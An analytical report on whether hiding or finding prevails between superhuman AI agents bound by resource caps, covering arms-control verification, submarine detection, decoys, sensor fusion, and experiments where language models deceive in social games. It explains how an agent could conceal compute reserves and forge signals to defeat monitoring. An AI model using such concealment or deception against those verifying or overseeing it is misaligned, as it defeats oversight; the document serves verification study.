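# Whether Concealment or Detection Prevails Between Superhuman Adversaries

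## The question and the ideas it rests on

A resource cap is an agreed limit on how much of a resource, such as computing power, energy, raw matter or weapons, each party to a deal may hold. If two superhuman agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act better than the best human experts at nearly every task, agree to such a cap, each would still benefit from a secret reserve. The reserve gives an agent an advantage if the other keeps to the limit, and protects it if the other is cheating too. The agreement therefore holds only if each agent expects the other to find a secret reserve early enough to respond. In this report, the hider is the party that conceals something and the seeker is the party that looks for it, so under a mutual cap each agent is both.

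Some people expect AI systems to get around this problem. Wei Dai's forum post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) suggests that AIs could cooperate far more easily than humans do. For example, two AIs could merge by combining their utility functions (the formal statements of what each wants) and acting as one from then on. But a merger would still require a search for hidden resources, because an agent that doesn't hand everything over to the merged system keeps a secret reserve, as before. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) raises a similar worry about agents that rebuild themselves so that others can read their workings. Even a full inspection would not easily show whether the agent had changed something in the outside world before it was rebuilt.

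### Four things that can be hidden

A hider can conceal four different facts about a stock:

- that it exists
- where it is
- what it contains
- what it is for

A party can hide an object's location, contents or purpose without hiding everything else about it. A navy that announces how many missile submarines it owns conceals only where they are. The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency), which inspects civil nuclear plants, lists dummy fuel assemblies among the concealment methods in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). A dummy assembly sits in plain view where a real one should be, and only its contents are false. Purpose can stay hidden even when everything else is known. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a data centre that runs AI work alongside other power-hungry computing. An inspector who reads the building's total power draw cannot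 tell how much of it goes to AI.

Cryptography mainly protects contents and purpose. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the key can read it. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. An agent can encrypt its inventory, its orders, and the programs and data inside its machines, so that even a seeker standing in front of the machines would learn little about what they hold or compute. But encryption does not reduce the size of the building that houses them or the power it uses.

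Those physical facts produce signatures, the traces that a hidden thing gives off, such as heat, sound, traffic or purchases. Signatures mainly reveal existence and location. An infrared image of a warm roof shows where something is using a lot of power, but not whether the machines inside are training a banned AI model or rendering a film. Two exceptions are steganography, which hides the existence of a message, and radiation, which can reveal what is inside a sealed container.

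A limit on all computing power applies to every chip, whatever its use, while a limit on military computing requires the seeker to sort permitted uses from forbidden ones. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) call the ease of that sorting "distinguishability" in *Dual Use Deception*. A warship differs from a cargo ship in size, shape and material, whereas many military drones look just like civilian ones. *Dual Use Deception* compares 24 weapon technologies and finds almost no arms control agreements over those that are both hard to distinguish and deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. To detect cheating with such technologies, a seeker needs intrusive inspections, which also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. A limit on total computing power makes the sorting easier, but inspections would still expose unrelated secrets because an advanced agent uses computing power for nearly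 everything it does.

### The argument for hiding

The hider knows the truth from the start, while the seeker has to infer it. The hider also chooses the hiding place, and can do so after studying how the seeker searches. The hider can use small buildings if the seeker watches large ones, or go to another region if the seeker watches one closely. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, describe the same advantage in war using the example of a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is worth far less than half as much as a complete one, because the attacker goes around it. A search that covers half the possible hiding places has the same defect, at least against a hider who knows which half.

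Dispersal, the splitting of a stock into many small parts kept in different places, also helps the hider, because each part has a weaker signature and a larger number of innocent objects resemble it. Encryption can prevent a seeker who captures one part from learning anything about the rest. The seeker also has to put in more effort, because it must think of every gap in its search while the hider needs only one. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less planning and coordination than a comprehensive defence does.

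### The argument for finding

A reserve is worth having because its owner can use it, but using it leaves traces. Running machines draw power, give off heat, and need parts when they break down. Making or buying them leaves traces too. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a hidden data centre could be exposed by infrared images, inspections, whistleblowers, or the records of suppliers, who sell many specialised components besides chips. Splitting the computers into small clusters defeats some of these methods, but not necessarily whistleblowers or a chain-of-custody system that tracks each chip from its maker.

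Time also works for the seeker, because the hider must succeed every day and the seeker needs to succeed once. If the chance of discovery on any one day is *p*, and each day's search is independent of the others, the chance of discovery within *n* days is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the chance of detection is one in a thousand each day, the chance of being detected at least once is about 31% after a year and 97% after ten. A seeker can also store recordings and search them again with better methods, so it may later find a mistake it missed at the time.

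Fear of discovery could limit the size of the hidden stock. The blog post *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (Continuations, 2025) imagines superintelligent systems that keep quiet by not accumulating too many resources, so that rivals will not attack them. If that is right, a hider can keep only a small reserve without taking a large risk, and the agreement may be able to tolerate a reserve that small.

This argument is weakest where it assumes that the seeker's chances are independent. If a hiding place defeats the seeker's sensors today, it will probably defeat the same sensors tomorrow, so repeating the search adds little. New sensors, surprise visits and accidents give the seeker chances that are closer to independent. The argument also fits some resources better than others. A computer does nothing for its owner while it is switched off, but a stored weapon may serve its whole purpose without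 running.

The two arguments also differ on which party resembles an attacker looking for a weak spot. It is the hider in the argument about space, because the hider needs only one place the seeker does not cover, and the seeker in the argument about time, because the seeker needs only one day on which the concealment fails.

### Why greater skill on both sides does not settle the matter

Superhuman ability need not decide whether concealment or detection prevails, because both adversaries have it. A hider that makes no careless mistakes would face a seeker that misses no clue, so their gains may cancel.

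The chance that a stock stays hidden is *P*(*H*, *S*), where *H* is the hider's ability and *S* is the seeker's. Equal proportional gains cancel exactly if *P*(*kH*, *kS*) = *P*(*H*, *S*) for every factor *k*, so that only the ratio of the two abilities matters. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), a model of computer security, centres on a similar ratio: how fast the defender detects an intruder compared with how fast the intruder gets through each defence. If both sides become ten times faster, the ratio does not change. But a small change in the ratio exponentially changes the number of attacks that the defender can withstand, so even a slight lasting edge for one side could matter a great deal. According to the paper, it is hard to say which way AI will push the ratio.

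Equal gains also don't have to cancel out. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and of the hunt for software flaws, growth in investment on both sides helps the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high. At first, the extra investment lets the attacker exploit more gaps. Later, the defender has covered nearly everything and few gaps remain. The mechanism carries over to a search for hidden stocks, which neither model covers, if the hider takes the attacker's place. Greater ability on both sides would favour the hider while the seeker can examine only a fraction of the possible sites, and would favour the seeker once it can examine almost all of them. Whether the seeker ever reaches that point depends on how many sites there are and how much effort it takes to examine each one.

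In the discussion under Dai's post, one participant proposed that wars happen only when at least one side does not know who would win, so AIs would fight less because they are better at establishing such facts. Another replied that the two sides often lack this knowledge because they are trying to deceive each other, and that it is unclear whether greater intelligence improves the ability to see through deception faster than the ability to deceive.

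Experiments with language models give this doubt some support. In *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025), ten AI players talked and voted over several rounds, with three secret traitors among them. All the players in a game ran on the same model, so changing the model changed the skill of both sides. With GPT-4o-mini, 33% of the traitors survived to the end and 55% of the honest players' votes fell on a traitor. With the stronger GPT-4o, 93% of the traitors survived and only 10% of the votes were right, although random voting would have hit a traitor about a third of the time in the first round. But each model played only ten games, results varied widely between games, and both models are now old. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) likewise reports that language models playing the party game Mafia were consistently harder to catch than human players. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent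 Systems* (Milkowski, 2026), however, AI players in 1,100 games of Among Us mostly equivocated when they deceived, and it rarely helped them win.

In all three, the seeker had little evidence besides the players' words and votes. *Rift* (2026) describes a test in which the seeker could see more. A measure computed from a model's internal activity perfectly separated its lies from its truthful answers, even when the model was told to make the lie sound natural. Access seems to have mattered more than cleverness, but a rival agent may never grant that access, and lying in conversation is different from hiding a warehouse full of chips.

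An asymmetry that skill does not remove could give one side the advantage. Some asymmetries come from mathematics. If certain calculations really are infeasible to reverse, even a brilliant codebreaker cannot reverse them. Others come from physics, since a conventional chip gives off heat however skilled its operator is. The rest come from cost, such as whether one more hiding place costs less than one more sensor.

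### Detection probability, false alarms and base rates

Detection probability is the chance that a search flags a hidden stock that is present. A false alarm is an innocent object that the search flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of innocent objects flagged. The base rate is the share of all searched objects that are hidden stocks. A seeker has to pick the signature out of the background, which is all the natural or innocent signals that resemble it. The lower the base rate, the larger the background is compared with the target.

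The base rate often determines whether a search is useful. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. At the 0.1-megawatt threshold, a seeker who has only electricity records must also consider ordinary mid-size commercial customers, which number in the millions. Suppose, for illustration, that ten sites are hidden in each group, and that a test catches 90% of hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones.

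| Sites searched | Hidden sites flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 9 | 8 | about 1 in 2 |
| 20,000 | 9 | 200 | about 1 in 23 |
| 2,000,000 | 9 | 20,000 | about 1 in 2,200 |

The test is equally good in every row. In the first row, inspectors could visit every flagged site within weeks. In the last, they would spend years inspecting innocent businesses, and the hider could plausibly dismiss any single alarm as an error. This qualifies the claim that a seeker needs only one success, because the seeker must also recognise that success.

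A second test helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. With the same error rates, it would cut the 200 false alarms in the middle row to about two and keep eight of the nine real finds. But the same site often misleads both tests. A refrigerated warehouse, for example, draws steady power day and night, much as a data centre does, and its cooling equipment may look similar from above.

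A seeker can usually catch more by accepting more false alarms, so a detection probability means little without the false alarm rate. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how advisers to the agency quantified its goals in 1977 using four measures: the amount of nuclear material that matters, the time allowed for detection, the detection probability and the false alarm probability. The first is closely related to the detection threshold, the smallest hidden stock that a seeker can reliably find. The more damage a reserve of a given size could do, the lower that threshold must be for a cap to hold.

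### Three checks that a cap needs

To know that a cap is holding, each party has to confirm three things about the other:

1. Its declared stocks stay within the limits.
2. Everything new that it acquires enters the count.
3. It has no undeclared capacity, meaning computing power or other resources that it holds but has not reported.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of AI agreements in nearly the same way, into preventing violations on monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls. For the other two tasks, inspectors already know which chips or factories to watch, and governments can switch the chips off or halt production as a last resort. To find hidden chips, inspectors must locate a facility that nobody has told them about, and a smaller facility is harder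 to find.

The IAEA's history supports this. Its inspectors used to check mainly that states had correctly reported the nuclear material at their declared sites. After undeclared material and activities were discovered in some states already under full safeguards, the agency began working in 1993 to verify that declarations were complete as well. It now reaches the "broader conclusion" about a state only if it finds no sign of diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, or undeclared material and activities elsewhere in the country. These three conditions correspond closely to the three checks. The agency reports only that it found no indications, which is weaker than proof that nothing is there, and how much weaker depends on the search's detection probability.

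The second check can reduce how often the third is needed. If no new chip escapes the count, the parties need to search for undeclared chips only once, when the agreement starts. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible today because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Superhuman agents might not depend on those companies for long. If an agent could secretly build its own chip factories, its rival would have to keep searching for undeclared capacity for as long as the cap lasted.

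## Missile submarines and the search for them

Navies have carried on an open-ended search of this kind since the Cold War. A ballistic missile submarine carries long-range nuclear weapons and must survive an enemy's first strike so that its country can still hit back. It can do this only while the enemy doesn't know where it is. The vessel is huge, about 170 metres long and 13 metres in diameter according to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025). Even so, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009, which Stefanick cites as a sign of how hard such vessels are to detect, even for each other.

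### How the signals fade

Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves, so navies search mainly by sound. A passive sonar is a set of underwater microphones that sends out no sound of its own. The strength of the sound that reaches it is

received level = source level − transmission loss

The source level is how loud the submarine is close up, and the transmission loss is how much the sound weakens on the way to the receiver. Both are measured in decibels, where every 10 decibels means a factor of ten in power. The operator has to pick the received sound out of the noise of ships, wind and waves.

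Sound that spreads evenly in all directions loses 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Suppose a submarine has a source level of 120 decibels and the background noise is 60 decibels. The sound has lost 60 decibels by 1,000 metres, so beyond that distance the submarine is fainter than the sea. Making the submarine 6 decibels quieter reduces that distance to 500 metres, and making it 20 decibels quieter reduces it to 100 metres.

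An operator can detect sounds somewhat fainter than the background noise by combining many microphones into a long array, which favours sound from one direction, or by listening for longer. But long arrays are awkward to carry or tow, and the ocean scrambles sound as it travels, so adding microphones or listening time improves detection less than it otherwise would.

Conditions in the water can matter more than the design of the submarine. Stefanick reports that noise in the deep South China Sea varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, and that near Hainan a small change in direction can alter the transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. In the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, shipping has recently raised the noise by about 10 decibels a decade. If nothing else changed, a 10-decibel increase would cut the detection distance in the example above to about a third.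 In simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), detection ranges also shrink in most areas as the oceans warm.

A Chinese naval study that Stefanick cites estimated how far away two American systems could detect Chinese submarines by sound in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. Broadband detection uses sound across many frequencies, while narrowband detection uses the steady tones of machinery.

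| Listening system | Method | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array towed by a ship | Broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Array towed by a ship | Narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Large seabed array | Broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| Large seabed array | Narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

A missile submarine does not need to move fast, so the column for slow submarines usually applies. The spread within each cell comes from uncertainty about noise and transmission loss.

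Active sonar sends out a pulse and waits for the echo, so it can find a silent submarine. But a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, which gives the submarine time to leave. In the Yellow Sea, one type of active sonar has a range of only 3.5 to 5 kilometres, depending on the season and the sonar's depth.

A steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the detection range takes a sensor eight times as sensitive. Stefanick puts the usual range at about 1,000 metres. New quantum magnetometers measure magnetic fields using the behaviour of atoms or superconducting circuits. Some developers claim a range of 6 kilometres for them, but the signal there is 216 times weaker than at 1 kilometre. The submarine's electric field is even less useful for detection because it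 disappears into natural noise within tens of metres.

### Searching for something that moves

With ranges this short, a seeker has to cover the ocean piece by piece. Stefanick works through an example in which ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines. Each target patrols its own region of 600,000 square kilometres, and two hunters search each region at 10 kilometres an hour, detecting everything within 10 kilometres on either side. Each pair sweeps 9,600 square kilometres a day, so it would be certain to find a stationary target within 63 days.

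A moving target can wander into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of having found it by time *t* is then roughly

1 − e<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>

where *T* is the 63 days that a full sweep takes. It takes about 180 days to reach 95%, and the chance never quite reaches 100%. The chance of having found all five targets is 77% after 180 days and only about 10% after 60. These figures flatter the seeker, because the example assumes that the hunters know the patrol regions, never have a false alarm and meet no resistance. The areas open to American missile submarines are about ten times larger.

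Time helps the seeker less than the argument for finding suggests, because submarines, unlike warehouses, move. Hunters have to follow each one they find until they have found the rest. During the Cold War the United States managed this by waiting outside Soviet ports, and a former commander of its Pacific Fleet recalled that the navy knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. That success depended on American submarines being much quieter than Soviet ones. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so a pursuer has to manoeuvre to locate the target, and it needs to be faster than the target while staying unheard. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a lead over Russia or China.

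An intruder searching for missile submarines can itself be found. If the defender's sensors find intruders at an average rate *a*, and an intruder finds missile submarines at an average rate *b*, the chance that the defender finds the intruder first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). This is 50% when the rates are equal, and rises to 75% if the defender then triples its sensors. China and Russia keep their missile submarines close to home partly for this reason. They can fill those waters with seabed sensors, mines and noisy active sonar, while the intruder has to stay quiet.

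### The case for transparent oceans

Some analysts expect these difficulties to disappear. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that a revolution in remote sensing has made an enemy's nuclear weapons harder to hide, and so easier to destroy before they can be used. Gottemoeller (2021) warns in *The Standstill Conundrum* that new sensors and the analysis of large data sets may expose submarines and mobile missiles.

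The claim about submarines is the weakest part of Lieber and Press's case. A reviewer for the International Security Studies Forum pointed out that the claim relies on Cold War data about Soviet submarines, which do not show how vulnerable submarines are today. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) objected in *New Era or New Error?* that Lieber and Press give no valid technical basis for their judgment about American missile submarines. A letter published by the American Physical Society complained more generally that Lieber and Press had not compared progress in detection with progress in concealment.

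A 2020 assessment from the Australian National University concluded that the oceans were likely to be transparent by the 2050s, with "likely" meaning a 75% probability. Williams explains in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* that she and her co-authors broke the question into a hierarchy of smaller ones, judged how far the evidence on each could be trusted, and combined those judgments into a probability. She calls the model inherently subjective, and it is better evidence of what a varied group of experts expected than of what any particular sensor can do.

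Engineers led by Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute simulated an AI system that combines data from sonar buoys, underwater sensors, radar and measurements of water temperature and salinity. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* (2025) reports that only about one submarine in 20 would escape. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) adds that the system coped with zigzag manoeuvres and decoys.

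But the simulation assumed that the sensors were already in place. In RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* (2025), Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal explain that it relied on several linked layers of active and passive sensors, and presumably on detailed knowledge of the target's sound. They conclude that it applies mainly to narrow passages and waters that China already controls. The 5% is therefore the chance of escaping from an area already covered by sensors, and is weak evidence of how a submarine would fare in the open Pacific.

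China is building something like that trap. *Statement for the Record* (Erickson, 2026) describes a layered detection system inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. China's ability to find submarines is much more limited farther out. A witness before the UK Parliament likewise said that NASA, in an experiment, had laid several kinds of sensor over a small area of coastal water and could see everything down to the seabed, but that nobody could do that across a whole ocean.

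### The sensors one by one

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, *International Security*, 2026) is the most recent survey of the technology. Sanchez finds that only AI processing of passive sonar can improve detection, and only gradually. He considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will emerge in the coming decades. A seminar abstract, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, gives his reasons for each technology, based on order-of-magnitude calculations.

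Quantum sensors do not address the problem that limits detection today. *Sensibility about Sensing* (Rand, 2024) supports this by comparing magnetometers. An established superconducting type can resolve fields of about 10<sup>−15</sup> tesla in one second of measurement, while newer diamond sensors reach about 10<sup>−12</sup> and cold-atom sensors about 10<sup>−10</sup>. Some of the new devices are smaller or easier to run, but they are not more sensitive. Even a thousandfold gain in sensitivity would extend the detection range only tenfold, and only if natural magnetic noise did not mask the signal first.

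**Advanced acoustic sensors** fail for the same reason, in Sanchez's view. The sonar equation suggests this is because a more sensitive microphone also picks up more of the sea's noise.

**Space-based sensors and lidar**, which measures the reflections of laser pulses, would need advances far beyond what now looks plausible. Stefanick's figures show the difficulty for lidar. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7,000 metres a second, so landing three pulses on a hull 10 metres wide takes roughly 2,000 pulses a second. At one joule per pulse, the laser would need about 2 kilowatts of power. Cloud, which covers 50% to nearly 80% of the Taiwan Strait on average, would still block the laser, and any other object 10 metres across would trigger a false alarm. Radar works through cloud and can sometimes detect a submarine's disturbance of the surface, but the chance of detection drops sharply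 if the submarine is slow or deep or the wind is strong.

**AI applied to passive sonar** is the exception, because it works on the comparison between signal and noise. In the unclassified studies Sanchez reviewed, the gains were incremental. Stefanick likewise finds that neural networks can classify sounds better than older methods when they have enough training data, but still get worse as the signal becomes fainter relative to the background noise. He expects the defender to benefit more, because it can record its own waters continuously and knows which vessels are there.

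Neither Sanchez nor Stefanick can rule out better results in secret programmes. Their agreement is still stronger evidence than the Australian forecast, because they check each proposed method against known physics.

### What superhuman research could change

Stefanick considers AI as a way to process and fake signals. A superhuman agent could also invent sensors and run the factories that make them. Forecasts covering decades of human research may therefore be of little use in predicting what such an agent could do in a few years.

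Some of the obstacles would remain even for a superhuman agent. A sonar recording contains limited information about what made the sound, and if the signal is weak enough relative to the noise, no algorithm can reliably recover it. False alarms also limit tracking. A tracking program joins separate detections into a path, and when too many detections are false, it starts to join those too. Stefanick reports that beyond a certain density of false alarms, which depends on the system, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power. Today's algorithms may fall well short of these limits, so a superhuman agent could still gain something by approaching them.

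Getting past such a limit requires better data, collected by moving closer or measuring something else. Nuclear reactors emit vast numbers of antineutrinos, nearly massless particles that seem an ideal signature because no material can block them. In *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, Hallsjö (2026) calculated what a detector containing 20,000 tonnes of liquid could do in the Strait of Gibraltar. While a submarine with a 100-megawatt reactor passed through, the detector would register an average of 1.6 of its antineutrinos, against 0.1 background events. An alarm triggered by two events would detect about half of all such submarines and go off falsely in 0.55% of six-hour watches.

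The gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain is about 800 kilometres wide. Hallsjö finds that 80 such detectors would give a signal of only about 1.6 sigma there, a level that background events alone would reach about one time in 20. With each detector at the Gibraltar alarm setting, the line would also produce nearly two false alarms a day. A slower submarine would give an even weaker signal, because its reactor would produce less power. Only a larger mass of detectors would help, because software cannot recover antineutrinos that pass through a detector without reacting.

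That is a limit of cost, and superhuman agents might remove it. Pimpale argues in the blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026) that AI could make known but expensive surveillance systems cheap enough to build on a huge scale. Stefanick rejects one such system as impractical. Following submarines across 10 million square kilometres of ocean would require a grid of about 100,000 underwater drones that can signal one another over 10 kilometres, with many more in transit or under repair. This is physically possible, but no navy could afford it today.

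A seeker using magnetic sensors with a range of 1 kilometre would need a much denser network, with about 5 million sensors to cover the same area without gaps, even if they all hung at the submarine's depth. Doubling the range would cut the number to a quarter but require eight times the sensitivity. *Quantifying the advantage of vector over scalar magnetic sensor networks for undersea surveillance* (2025) shows that a sparse network measuring the direction of the field as well as its strength can outperform a denser one measuring strength alone.

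If each of the 5 million sensors gave one false alarm a year, the network would produce almost 14,000 a day. But a real submarine would set off neighbouring sensors one after another, which random noise rarely does. A dense network therefore both shortens the distance to the target and gives the seeker repeated, partly independent evidence, which a single sensor cannot provide however good its software.

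Sensors scattered across an ocean need power and a way to report, and the hider could jam their signals, destroy them or add decoys. Cheap manufacturing would help the hider as well as the seeker. Stefanick expects new technology to protect missile submarines faster than it exposes them, mainly because a defender works close to its own ports while the seeker has to maintain equipment thousands of kilometres away. This judgment is about present-day navies and would be weaker if drones could maintain and replace one another at sea.

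Whether a seeker can find a small, quiet, moving object in a noisy medium depends mostly on how the detection range compares with the area to be searched. In a strait or a well-equipped coastal sea, the seeker can already place sensors close enough together to have a good chance. In the open ocean, the hider has the advantage. Better analysis alone is unlikely to change that, but an enormous number of cheap sensors might, if the seeker could keep them working. Submarines also have to be built and repaired in port, where Stefanick assumes satellites can see them, so a rival could count a fleet without knowing where its submarines are on patrol.

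## Decoys and forged signals against machine sensing

A submarine stays hidden by giving off as little as possible, but a hider can also add false signals, so that the seeker detects many objects but cannot tell which ones matter. This method suits land warfare, where a tank that makes no sound and sends no signals still shows up in a photograph.

Military planners long expected better sensors to defeat such tricks. Lin (2025) recalls in *More Data Is Not the Answer* that the chief of the US Air Force predicted in 1996 that it would soon be possible to track and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, thinks AI will instead help deception. He argued this with Marjory Blumenthal in *Military Deception* (2019) and developed the argument in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Lin reviews.

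### Why AI might help the hider more

The argument starts from the hider's advantage in data. A hider can record its own launchers and radios as often as it likes, and train an AI system to imitate them. The seeker has to train its system on whatever data it can collect, which is noisy, incomplete and possibly forged. Lin adds that the hider can test countermeasures on its own simulators, while the seeker has to plan without knowing what they will be.

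Software that spots forgeries may not help the seeker much, because it learns by comparing fakes with genuine examples, and the hider can limit how many genuine examples the seeker gets. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that a hider could also add the typical flaws of a forgery to its real radio traffic, so that it looks fake too.

This difference would be smaller between two agents that use the same kinds of equipment. An agent that runs its own data centres knows what one looks like from outside and could build a disguised one to practise on, though it still wouldn't know which disguises its rival had chosen.

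Geist and Blumenthal use the term "fog of war machine" for an automated planner of deception. They note that human planners have worked haphazardly, and that British deception staff in the Second World War planned deceptions rather like students preparing a hoax. An automated planner would treat deception as an optimisation problem. Given a stock of decoys, a set of real movements and a model of the enemy's sensors, it would search for the combination that leaves the enemy with the worst picture, and search again whenever the enemy reacts. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (2025) describes a very small planner of this kind. It chooses which sensor readings to alter, within a fixed budget, to maximise the chance that a robot ends up at a decoy goal.

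Forged signals could come from a generative adversarial network, a pair of AI systems in which one produces fakes, the other learns to detect them, and each improves in response to the other. This technique generates photorealistic faces of imaginary people, and Geist and Blumenthal expect that it could also produce convincing fake sensor readings of military targets.

RAND returned to the idea in January 2026 in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), which includes hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions. According to ScienceBlog's summary, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a fog-of-war machine would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage, generate fake radio traffic, and sometimes reveal real forces to add to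 the confusion. The report predicts that uncertainty will persist and perhaps grow, even if AI combines sensor data far faster than human analysts can. However, it calls this assessment preliminary, and it adds little independent support to Geist's argument because he is one of its seven authors.

### Misleading a seeker or making its data unintelligible

*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of deception. M-type deception makes the victim more certain of something false. Before D-Day, for example, the Allies convinced German commanders that the invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais rather than Normandy. A-type deception increases ambiguity, so the victim doesn't know what to believe.

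A fog-of-war machine could do either, but Geist and Blumenthal are especially interested in ambiguity. They illustrate it with a computer-generated picture that looks like a cluttered room at first glance but contains no identifiable object. If a hider arranged decoys, fake traffic and real equipment in a similar way, the seeker's sensors could all work perfectly and still deliver data that neither people nor AI could interpret. Geist's book also describes "engineered multistability", which another review of the book, Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, explains as a situation built to support several plausible readings, none of which the seeker can immediately confirm or rule out.

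Misleading someone takes more work, because the hider needs a single false story that fits everything the victim can observe. Ryan and Singer cite Jones's Lemma, a maxim named after a British wartime scientist, which holds that deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels of information. It also holds that the deception becomes more believable as the hider controls more of those channels.

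In war, ambiguity may be enough, because the enemy has to act anyway and will waste some of its effort. Under a resource cap, ambiguity would be a poor choice, because a rival that couldn't make sense of its data about a site would have good reason to demand a visit. A convincing false picture would give the rival no such reason, so a cheat would usually want to mislead, and extra sensors make that kind of deception harder.

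### What decoys do to the seeker's odds

Decoys work by lowering the base rate of real targets. Suppose that 10 real launchers stand among 1,000 decoys, and that a sensor flags 95% of real launchers and 5% of decoys. On average, it flags 9.5 real launchers and 50 decoys, so roughly 1 in 6 flagged objects is real.

The seeker can then point a second sensor at the flagged objects and keep only those that both sensors flag. This helps less if the same decoys fool both sensors. The table assumes that the second sensor also flags 95% of real launchers.

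| Test | Real launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Two sensors, half the decoys that fool the first also fool the second | 9.0 | 25 | 27% |
| Two sensors, every decoy that fools the first also fools the second | 9.0 | 50 | 15% |

A flag from one sensor is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely for a real launcher as for a decoy, so each flag from an independent sensor multiplies the odds that an object is real by 19. Those odds start at 1 to 100, rise to 19 to 100 after the first flag, and reach 361 to 100 after the second. To offset the second sensor just by adding decoys, the hider would need 19,000 of them instead of 1,000.

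Improving the decoys would usually be cheaper. An inflatable launcher may look right in a photograph but too cold in an infrared image, which a small heater can fix. The outcome then depends on whether the seeker can add new kinds of measurement more cheaply than the hider can make decoys that fool them.

### Sensor fusion and its assumptions

Sensor fusion combines data from many sensors into one picture. A fusion program has to work out which detections from different sensors belong to the same object, estimate where that object is and how it is moving, and judge what it is. If three sensors each detect 10 objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the detections. With 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10<sup>36</sup>.

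Programs don't have to try every combination, but the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The RAND report and Geist's book both rely on this result. Lin points out that it concerns the worst cases, which real battlefields may rarely produce, and that programs can often find a nearly optimal answer with far less computation if their simplifying assumptions are correct. A hider would try to create the worst cases and break the assumptions, but NP-hardness doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

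Wrong assumptions are the more serious problem for a superhuman seeker, because faster calculation doesn't correct them. In the third row of the table, a seeker that assumes the two sensors err independently will calculate that 78% of its flags are real. The arithmetic is right, but the true share is 27%. Geist and Blumenthal conclude that wrong assumptions will mislead even a superintelligent AI. *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016) adds that an opponent who conceals some facts and plants false ones can partly predict which wrong conclusion the program will reach.

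Two programs can also produce different results from the same data. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology sketches a Ukrainian commander whose two software systems recommend different targets because different suppliers built them. Both systems use the same data, including more than 600,000 reports of enemy positions a month.

A superhuman analyst could question its own assumptions and test them. If it expected about eight of ten flagged objects to be real launchers, but inspected them and found only two or three, it would know that something was wrong. So Geist and Blumenthal's point is strongest when the seeker cannot inspect a sample up close.

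### What the war in Ukraine shows

Since 2024, Russia has launched unarmed decoy drones made of foam or wood alongside its armed Shahed and Geran drones to deceive Ukrainian air defences. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, reports that each decoy carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly enough to make a small drone look like an armed one. He cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms.

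Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends at least 50 times what the attacker did. Ukraine responded partly by building cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone. A defender with interceptors that cheap can afford to shoot at both decoys and armed drones, so it has much less need to tell them apart.

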